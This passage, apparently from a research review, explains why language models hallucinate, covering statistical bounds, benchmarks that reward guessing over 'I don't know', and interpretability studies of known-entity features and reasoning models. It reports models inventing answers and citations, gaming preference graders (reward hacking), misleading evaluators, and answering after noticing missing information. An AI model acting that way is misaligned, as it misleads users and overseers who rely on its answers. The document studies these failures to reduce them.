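The bound includes a 2 because each question has two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know". Its long term allows for chance in which facts reached the training data. For a calibrated model and 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, although the expected error rate is still close to 20%. The bound can't be much improved, because OpenAI also describes a calibrated model that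 reproduces every answer in its training data and picks at random for the rest, and its error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate.

That model can output "I don't know", but it does so only as often as the training text does. People seldom publish the fact that they don't know someone's birthday. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that a model is unlikely to stop partway through and output that it has no idea, because such retractions are rare in its training text.

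The figure of 20% also holds only if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Users will see fewer errors if they ask only about celebrities, and more if they ask about little-known people such as their neighbours. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn.

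### An experiment with film facts and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 statements that listed a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%.

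A rise to only 50% is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which increased along with the share of facts seen once. But Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality term by term, so their results support the direction of the relationship more than the formula.

They also deliberately miscalibrated some models. When they fine-tuned a small model called T5-Small on synthetic biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts it had seen, which left less probability for unfamiliar combinations. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

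The results were different for GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. Repeating examples late in training made both versions of GPT-2 hallucinate more, while repeating them early reduced hallucination by 8–10%. So miscalibration can reduce hallucination, but the effect depends on how one introduces it. These models are tiny by current standards. The listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, appear to be Kalai and Vempala themselves, so the review was not entirely independent.

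### Spelling, weak models and bad data

Language models rarely misspell words, even though they learn spelling and birthdays through the same training. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough English can reject "Greatings" in a sentence it has never seen. Because it makes few mistakes on the Is-It-Valid test, the theorem sets no meaningful lower limit on its errors. Similarly, in an arithmetic example from Kalai and Vempala, a model that has learned the rule can get 572 < 120,523 right without having seen those two numbers together.

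Citations fit the argument less well. Kalai and Vempala argue that most publications appear several times in the training data, because authors advertise them and indexes list them. If so, few references appear only once, and there is no statistical need for a model to invent any. The same seems to apply to court decisions that later judges cite repeatedly, yet ChatGPT invented several decisions for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. One possible explanation is that a model has limited capacity and must also store many other kinds of information. Another is that the lawyers wanted precedents for a position with little support, in which case remembering every real decision would not have produced what they asked for.

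A model can also be too weak to learn a pattern that does exist. OpenAI's example is the trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so it gives both sentences the same completions. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

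Much larger models have made similar mistakes when counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when OpenAI asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. It avoided the error by using a better method and needed no additional facts.

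Models can also give false answers by repeating falsehoods from their training data. The theorem does not cover these because it assumes clean data. OpenAI notes that post-training reduces some of them, such as conspiracy theories. Other causes listed in the paper are prompts unlike anything in training and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.

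### Is fabrication inevitable?

In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Santosh Vempala raised the objection that a model which always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem allows for this through *δ*. Such a model gives one reply a probability of 1, but that reply hardly ever occurs in the training data, so *δ* is close to 1 and the lower bound falls to about zero. A model that only recites its training examples also avoids errors by being a poor model of language, and its *δ* cancels the rest of the bound in the same way.

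Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. A model that gave the same random date for every birthday, with complete confidence, would be badly miscalibrated and wrong almost every time. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's original framework depends on "innovation", the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, and under the framework's assumptions a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

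Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, their lower limit disappears once the training data are large enough, which left open the possibility that more data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava also derive limits that do not shrink as the training data grow. More data may leave fewer facts for a model to invent, but it cannot by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

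The framework achieves this partly by simplifying what counts as true. A statement is a fact if it could have come from the same source as the training data, and a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia would be a hallucination, even if it were true. The framework also ignores prompts. Das and Srivastava call this a significant simplification but argue that the conclusions would be at least as strong in a realistic setting.

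The most questionable assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for a stranger's birthday, but Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, under this assumption, a model could discover almost nothing. They add a "frontier" of statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If each of these has an even chance of being true, a model that generates them will make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on more facts that appeared only once also made more discoveries.

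A defender of the original framework could reply that the bound was never about discoveries, because they follow from underlying rules and so are not arbitrary facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues reject this reply because scientists often reach discoveries through guesses that the evidence does not yet determine. Their argument seems to be a fair restriction on the theorem's scope, and it does not affect the birthday case.

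Some researchers claim much more broadly that hallucination is inevitable, based on computability theory, which studies what programs can do in principle. A standard example from that field is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. OpenAI cites *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) among the works that describe hallucination as unavoidable, and Das and Srivastava class it as computability theory.

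Limits of this kind apply to every program, however its developers trained it. But they show only that a program that has to answer every question will fail on some, not how often it will fail or that it will fail on anything as simple as a birthday. They also don't rule out a program that replies "I don't know" whenever it cannot find the answer. OpenAI describes such a program, which never hallucinates. It answers from a fixed database of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

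Such a program can answer very little. OpenAI points to other theoretical work that finds a similar trade-off: for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A system can avoid errors by attempting less, but whether that is practical depends on how much users would lose.

The statistical theorem is narrower than the results from computability theory because it covers only models that fit the distribution of their training text, but unlike them it gives a rate of hallucination. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for "base models", which have only been pretrained. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The paper attributes post-training's failure to do so largely to tests that give no credit for "I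 don't know".

### Missing files and correct code

The theorem explains why a model invents a stranger's birthday much better than it explains why a model summarises a report it never received. Unlike a question about a stranger's birthday, a request with no attachment shows what is missing, so the model needs only a simple rule, not a memorised fact, to reply "I see no file".

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge a similar limit. They see no clear statistical reason why a model must invent things about a source text it has been given, because a system could compare its output with the source and discard anything that does not match. If the source is missing, that check would discard the whole summary. In the theorem's terms, a model that writes the summary anyway has failed an easy item on the Is-It-Valid test, and the theorem does not explain why.

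The training text may be part of the reason. Many emails refer to an attachment, and the replies discuss what was in it, but a text corpus may contain the emails without the attachment. A model trained on those emails would learn to imitate people who had read a file it has not seen. OpenAI's theorem leaves out errors that depend on context outside the prompt and the response, so it can't settle this conjecture.

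A user who asks a model to find the bug in correct code is asking for something that does not exist. Kalai and Vempala mention a comparable prompt, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", which may have no true completion. They treat such prompts as a separate cause of hallucination, and their proof assumes that there is no prompt. The later theorem does include prompts, but it adds little here because the code determines whether a function returns the larger of two numbers. If a model misreads the comparison sign, it is too weak to capture the pattern, like the trigram model. If it can read the sign correctly and still reports a bug, there must be another cause, perhaps the wording of the request or what later training rewarded.

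## Why does later training often fail to teach a model to say it does not know?

A pretrained model imitates its training text, in which people seldom reply "I see no file". In post-training, developers could teach it that reply by writing it into their example answers or rewarding the model for using it. OpenAI explains why post-training often fails to do this by comparing a model to a student taking an exam. If the exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by making one up.

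### Why a guess never costs a point

Suppose a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. Under this marking scheme the answer earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday earns only 1/365 of a point on average, but over thousands of questions a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. A model with a search tool still gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

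OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine mark each reply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of these is SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair real software and succeeds if its patch passes a set of tests. A model that reports lacking the information to fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details. Several of the other nine also use a language model to grade replies, and it may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

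### Penalties and confidence thresholds

Some exams for people discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. OpenAI proposes that benchmarks do the same and state the rule in the question. The test's designer picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then:

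*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering improves the model's score on average when this value is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and *pt* cancels from both sides to leave *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is higher than the threshold.

The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence. A model should abstain wherever the figure is negative.

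| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's paper lists a penalty of 2 points for a threshold of 0.75, but this seems to be a mistake, since a 2-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule with smaller point values. A right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, so the average score for answering is *p* − *t*.

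The rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to estimate *p*. A model that is 95% sure of every answer will not abstain at any of these thresholds.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
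| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Out of every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more and got only two more right. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

A penalty of one point per error would reverse the ranking, with GPT-5-thinking-mini scoring −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. Both would do worse than a model that answered nothing, although this comparison is a little unfair because neither model's instructions mentioned a penalty. The results also do not show why the newer model abstains more, because the two models differ in many other ways.

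### Reinforcement learning on questions that all have answers

OpenAI argues that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, by motivating developers to build models that guess. Reinforcement learning has a more direct effect because it changes the model itself. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If "I don't know" never scores any points, training will tend to remove it.

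Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0.

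The researchers then tested the models on questions without answers. Some were mathematics problems with essential information removed. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 are on a blackboard, and someone erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "starting at 1", the answer could also be 21 or 37, among others. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers on the board and answered 37.

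On one set of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30% of the questions before training and 8% after. The rate fell for all four models on all three test sets, and in eleven of the twelve cases it ended below 10%. However, these models rarely refused even before training. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that instead explained what was missing got no credit.

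The researchers also trained the models with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned the point. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 73% of the researchers' own unanswerable problems, compared with 1% after standard training. The smallest model hardly changed until the share of unanswerable training problems reached 30%. This is some of the most direct evidence that rewards matter, because the researchers changed what the training rewarded but started from the same models.

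### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the same effect in models that other developers had trained. Their benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some about unsettled matters, some with false premises and some with missing details. The researchers created some of the questions with missing details by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

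Larger models did not do noticeably better. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average score. Models trained to reason step by step did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science problems, the kind they had trained on. They often invented the missing details and then solved the completed problem.

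When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 before it answered, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of incomplete problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The 24% does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating worked solutions written by other models. The Tülu 3 family of models provides better evidence because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published a copy after each stage of post-training. For most kinds of question, abstention improved over the first two stages, which use example answers and then preferences between replies. It declined in the third stage, which uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

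Questions with missing details were an exception. Abstention on these dropped sharply in the first stage, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples for that stage may have included few incomplete requests. If so, the model was trained on thousands of requests followed by full answers and hardly any followed by a question such as "How much does your dog weigh?"

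### Example answers with facts the model never learned

Example answers can also contain facts that the model lacks. Suppose someone writing an example answer about a minor novelist looks up her birthplace and includes it, but the birthplace did not appear in the pretraining text. Training on that answer may teach the model the birthplace, or it may teach the model to name a birthplace whether or not it has learned one.

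In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model that has since been replaced. They first asked the model each question 170 times, varying the example questions and settings, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

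The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. When the researchers trained it only on unknown facts and stopped early, it correctly answered 95.6% of questions about the facts it had known best. After 50 passes through the same examples, it answered only 55.8% correctly. A model trained for just as long on partly known facts still answered 97.5% correctly.

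Developers can avoid most of this by stopping early or removing the unknown facts. The experiment measured wrong answers, not whether a model chooses to answer, so it supports the "name a birthplace anyway" explanation only indirectly. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues (2024) later found that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the example answers it saw for unknown facts during fine-tuning. This suggests that the form of those examples matters a good deal, and a model whose examples answer unfamiliar questions with a confident birthplace will probably do the same. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts.

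### Raters who do not check

Developers also train models on human preferences. A rater compares two replies and picks the better one, and the developer often trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices. The chatbot then learns to produce replies that score highly. A rater who does not check whether a sales report was attached may well prefer a complete summary of it to the reply "I see no attachment". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding length and confidence over accuracy will push a model towards detailed fabrications, and that using language models as graders makes this worse.

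*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a related contest mathematically. Two systems answer a question, only one has the relevant information, and a person tries to pick the informed one. The uninformed system does best by giving a moderate answer, because that is more likely to agree with what the person already knows. In the sales example, a claim that revenue rose slightly is safer than a claim that it tripled. The person can partly counteract this by how they choose between the answers.

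The closest thing to a measurement is in Naboulsi (2026), *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as the number in a reply, without information about whether the sources existed. It preferred post-trained models' replies to pretrained models' replies 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

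No human raters took part, so this shows what an evaluator who counted citations would reward, not how people choose. Naboulsi cites a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) that found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators, though nobody had trained them to.

### A direct test with fake citations

Naboulsi's main experiments tested whether fake citations follow the pattern that would be expected if reward hacking caused them. He registered his predictions in advance, then put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of three openly available models, taken before post-training and after each stage of it. Some questions were about well-known works, others were about obscure ones, and the rest had no correct citation.

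Post-training raised the estimated share of replies with an invented or misused citation from 4.8% to 56.7% on questions about obscure works. Asking for at least two citations raised the share across all questions from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models, but lowered it from 9% to 1% in the pretrained ones. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect.

These results partly reflect how rarely pretrained models cite anything, since a model that gives no sources when asked cannot invent any. Only 5% of one pretrained model's replies contained a citation, compared with 76% for its final version.

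Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where an honest model would often have to abstain, but fabrication rose no more steeply for those than for well-known works. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because models that had simply learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request.

The timing also counts against an explanation based on rewards. Most of the increase in fabrication came in the first stage of post-training, in which the models imitate example answers and nobody scores their replies. The second stage, which uses preferences, did increase the number of citations (from 0.89 to 1.37 per reply in the smaller Tülu 3 model), as one would expect if preferences favour replies with more sources.

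### Telling the model how it will be scored

If models guess because guessing raises their scores, a model that understands the scoring should guess less when errors are penalized more heavily. OpenAI tested this on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of its paper published in *Nature*. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored lower than a model that always abstained.

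Moon ran a more detailed test on 12 versions of four smaller open models. With the scoring rule in the prompt and a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of factual questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference with that line and slightly reduced abstention without it. The mention of abstaining therefore affected the models' responses much more than the threshold did.

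Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. If that probability is 70%, a model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models seem to respond more to instructions about when to abstain. Moon reports that in work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), large models abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, though GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. Tests with a single threshold are hard to interpret, because a paragraph in the prompt about scoring also reminds the model that it may decline. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) acknowledges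 this problem in its own test, in which newer models such as GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash faced a nine-point penalty.

OpenAI's argument is about how scoring affects the way developers train models, so none of these tests refutes it. A model that learned to guess in training may keep guessing even when the prompt gives new scoring rules. But the results count against the idea that models work out the best strategy for each test. They also suggest that stating a penalty in a benchmark's instructions will have little effect unless developers train for it.

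### Can incentives be the whole cause?

The scoring of popular benchmarks does not determine how often models abstain, since even models from the same developer abstain at very different rates. In Moon's test, under the same rule at a threshold of 0.75, versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 abstained on 48% to 70% of questions, while versions of its Tülu 3 abstained on only 5% or 6%. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 1% of the SimpleQA questions and its GPT-5-thinking-mini on 52%, although the two models competed on much the same leaderboards.

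This is a good objection to the claim that leaderboards leave developers no choice, since OpenAI evidently could release a model that was two points less accurate but made far fewer errors. It is a weaker objection to the claim that training rewards matter, because developers who face the same leaderboards can reward different things in training, and a developer can change its rewards from one year to the next. Models also differ before the reward is applied. The four that Shi and colleagues trained started with different refusal rates, and the same reward lowered all of them.

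*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the more sweeping objection that a language model has to produce some continuation and has no mechanism for withholding one, so incentives can change only the style of what it generates. The premise is true, but "I don't know" is also a continuation. For the user's purposes, a model that produces it has abstained, and Shi and colleagues showed that training can make a model produce it much more or much less often.

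Incentives don't explain all of the behaviour. While still learning from example answers, the Tülu 3 models became worse at abstaining when details were missing, and the models in Naboulsi's test gave replies with invented or misused citations far more often. OpenAI's argument could also apply to this stage if developers choose examples that help a model do well on benchmarks, but neither study tested that. The simpler explanation is that the examples nearly always show someone supplying what the user asked for.

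## Does the model register that the information is missing?

If the example answers in post-training nearly always supply what the user asked for, a model could learn to invent answers in two ways. It might develop no internal signal that information is missing, and produce invented answers the same way it produces remembered ones. Or it might develop such a signal and answer anyway. The replies could look identical, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to tell the two apart. The difference affects the remedy, because a model that already has the signal only has to learn to act on it. It also affects whether anyone can fairly call the reply a lie.

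### Looking inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as whether a question has an answer. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to appear with a recognisable concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model is running to test whether the output changes.

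### The familiar-name circuit

Anthropic used features and interventions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, handles questions about people. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, in which researchers train a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, then trace how each step in its computation affects later ones.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question and pushes the model to reply that it has too little information. If the question contains a familiar name, "known entity" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, it apologised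 and replied that it could find no record of him.

Without the chat format, the same model continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", as we would expect from pretraining. Post-training had therefore taught this model to abstain in at least some cases where a pretrained model would guess.

The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model stopped declining to answer and replied that he played chess. When they suppressed those features while asking about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" in place of the sport.

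Similar failures happen without any intervention. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them enough. For Josh Batson, who is less famous, the model declined to name a paper even without intervention.

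The model seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer the question. This is a reasonable shortcut, since a model that has read a lot about someone has usually read the relevant facts too. It fails when the model recognizes the name but hasn't learned the particular fact.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The circuit also concerns names, and a request to summarise a missing sales report may not contain an unfamiliar name. The experiments do not show what would suppress the "can't answer" features in that case.

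### Known and unknown entities in open models

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported related signals in Gemma 2, a family of openly available Google models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on the names in one group but not the other.

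One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both features worked for all four types of entity.

When the researchers boosted the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The same boost also made it decline a question about a famous player. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. These boosts were about twice the size of the model's ordinary activations in those layers, so the results are weak evidence of what the features do in normal use.

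In a more informative experiment, they altered the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it could no longer write anything along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally relies on this signal to decline. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B.

The signals also affect how the model retrieves facts. Components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and some carry facts about a named entity to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names.

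Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained version of Gemma, although the model learned to decline such questions only in post-training. Post-training seems to have reused an existing signal. If so, developers may not have to teach a model to recognise unfamiliar names, only to connect that recognition to answering "I don't know".

In the smaller Gemma model, the entity features were loosely connected to the model's answers about what it knew. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model favoured "yes" even for unknown ones, and boosting the features changed its answer only slightly.

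The researchers also looked at questions that a Gemma chat model had answered instead of declining. One feature, measured before the answer began, tended to be more active when the answer would be wrong. As a predictor of wrong answers, it scored 73.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The warning is real but weak, so a model that declined whenever the feature was active would also withhold many correct answers. The feature also responds to sentences about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It may therefore represent the general idea of something being unknown more than the model's own ignorance.

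### H-neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons, the basic computing units of the network. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions from six models and trained a probe to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, using the neurons' activity on the words of the answer itself. The training method forced the probe to use very few neurons, typically fewer than one in a thousand, which the researchers named H-neurons.

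The probes classified 70% to 84% of trivia answers correctly, depending on the model, and 66% to 76% of answers to biomedical questions. The researchers also asked the models about things they had made up, such as the manufacturer of a fictitious medicine. On these questions, the probe's accuracy was 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B but only 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was lower than that of a probe using randomly chosen neurons. For Mistral-7B, a probe using random neurons reached 80.9%, so the signal was not confined to the H-neurons.

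They then multiplied the H-neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises (one described the feathers of cats), follow misleading text, drop a right answer when the user objected, and help with harmful requests, though the rise was not smooth for every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the request even when that means saying something false. If they are right, the same tendency could produce both invented facts and invented bugs, because a user who asks for the bug in correct code is also supplying a false premise.

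A later test makes the causal claim look weaker. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version of the method to Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. The probes again predicted wrong answers, very well for biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance for a set of general web questions.

Switching off the nine H-neurons that the researchers found for trivia in Gemma lowered its share of right answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, which they describe as a modest but statistically significant effect. However, switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop might come from disturbing any neurons at all. In the medical model, switching off the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while switching off random neurons raised it by 1.8 points. These experiments measured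 accuracy, not compliance, so they do not directly contradict the earlier result.

Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of the 22 H-neurons in their Gemma tests were closely correlated with neurons the probe had not selected. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the list changed considerably, and no neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets of questions. H-neurons therefore look more like a few samples of a signal spread over many neurons than a dedicated source of hallucination.

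### Reasoning models that detect the problem and answer anyway

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so researchers can look for signs that a model has detected the missing information in its text as well as in its activations. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* examined both in five open models, using the unanswerable mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The prompt told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they abstained on only 17% to 54% of these problems.

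In some failures, the model invented an answer. In the problem about the television offer, it assumed a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the question. In others, it kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit, often after writing that the problem might lack information. The paper calls this "cognitive fixation".

To find out what the models could have answered earlier, the researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases of fixation, the model could correctly abstain at one of these points. It could also do so in a notable share of the cases that had ended in an invented answer. Because a model might produce "I don't know" by chance, the researchers also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable, and a high proportion of the explanations were correct. However, this follow-up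 is a leading question because it reveals that something is wrong, which the original problem did not.

The researchers also trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. By then, some of the models may have written that information was missing, so a probe could be detecting that written conclusion rather than one the model hadn't stated.

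The title's claim that the models err "knowingly" is also stronger than some of the paper's evidence supports. When the researchers measured how confidently the models generated "I don't know" at the interruptions, confidence was lower when the models went on to fail than when they went on to abstain. The paper explains this by suggesting that the models recognise the flaw but lack the confidence to act on it, which sounds more like unresolved doubt than knowledge.

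In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model notices that information is missing but still answers. They had a language model judge whether the reasoning identified the missing information, and checked these judgments against human annotations. They then counted how often the model abstained in its final reply.

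The rates below are for two open models after reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises. Before this training, the models abstained on only 21.1% and 18.6% of such problems. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that a model abstained only when it had detected the missing premise.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the missing information | 77.8% | 64.7% |
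| Abstained in the final reply | 63.6% | 52.7% |
| Detected it but did not abstain | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Neither detected it nor abstained | 22.2% | 35.3% |

On this assumption, each model answered anyway in nearly one in five of the cases where it had detected the problem. Gu and colleagues nearly eliminated this failure with a different training method. But in most of the remaining failures, the reasoning contained no sign of detection. For DeepSeek, these were about three times as common as failures after detection. The proportions might be different in models without the extra training.

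### Can a probe detect a mirage?

A model that accepts images can describe an image it was never given, or answer questions about it. Researchers call this a mirage. Some models answer such questions confidently, and it would be useful to know whether their activations differ when they do.

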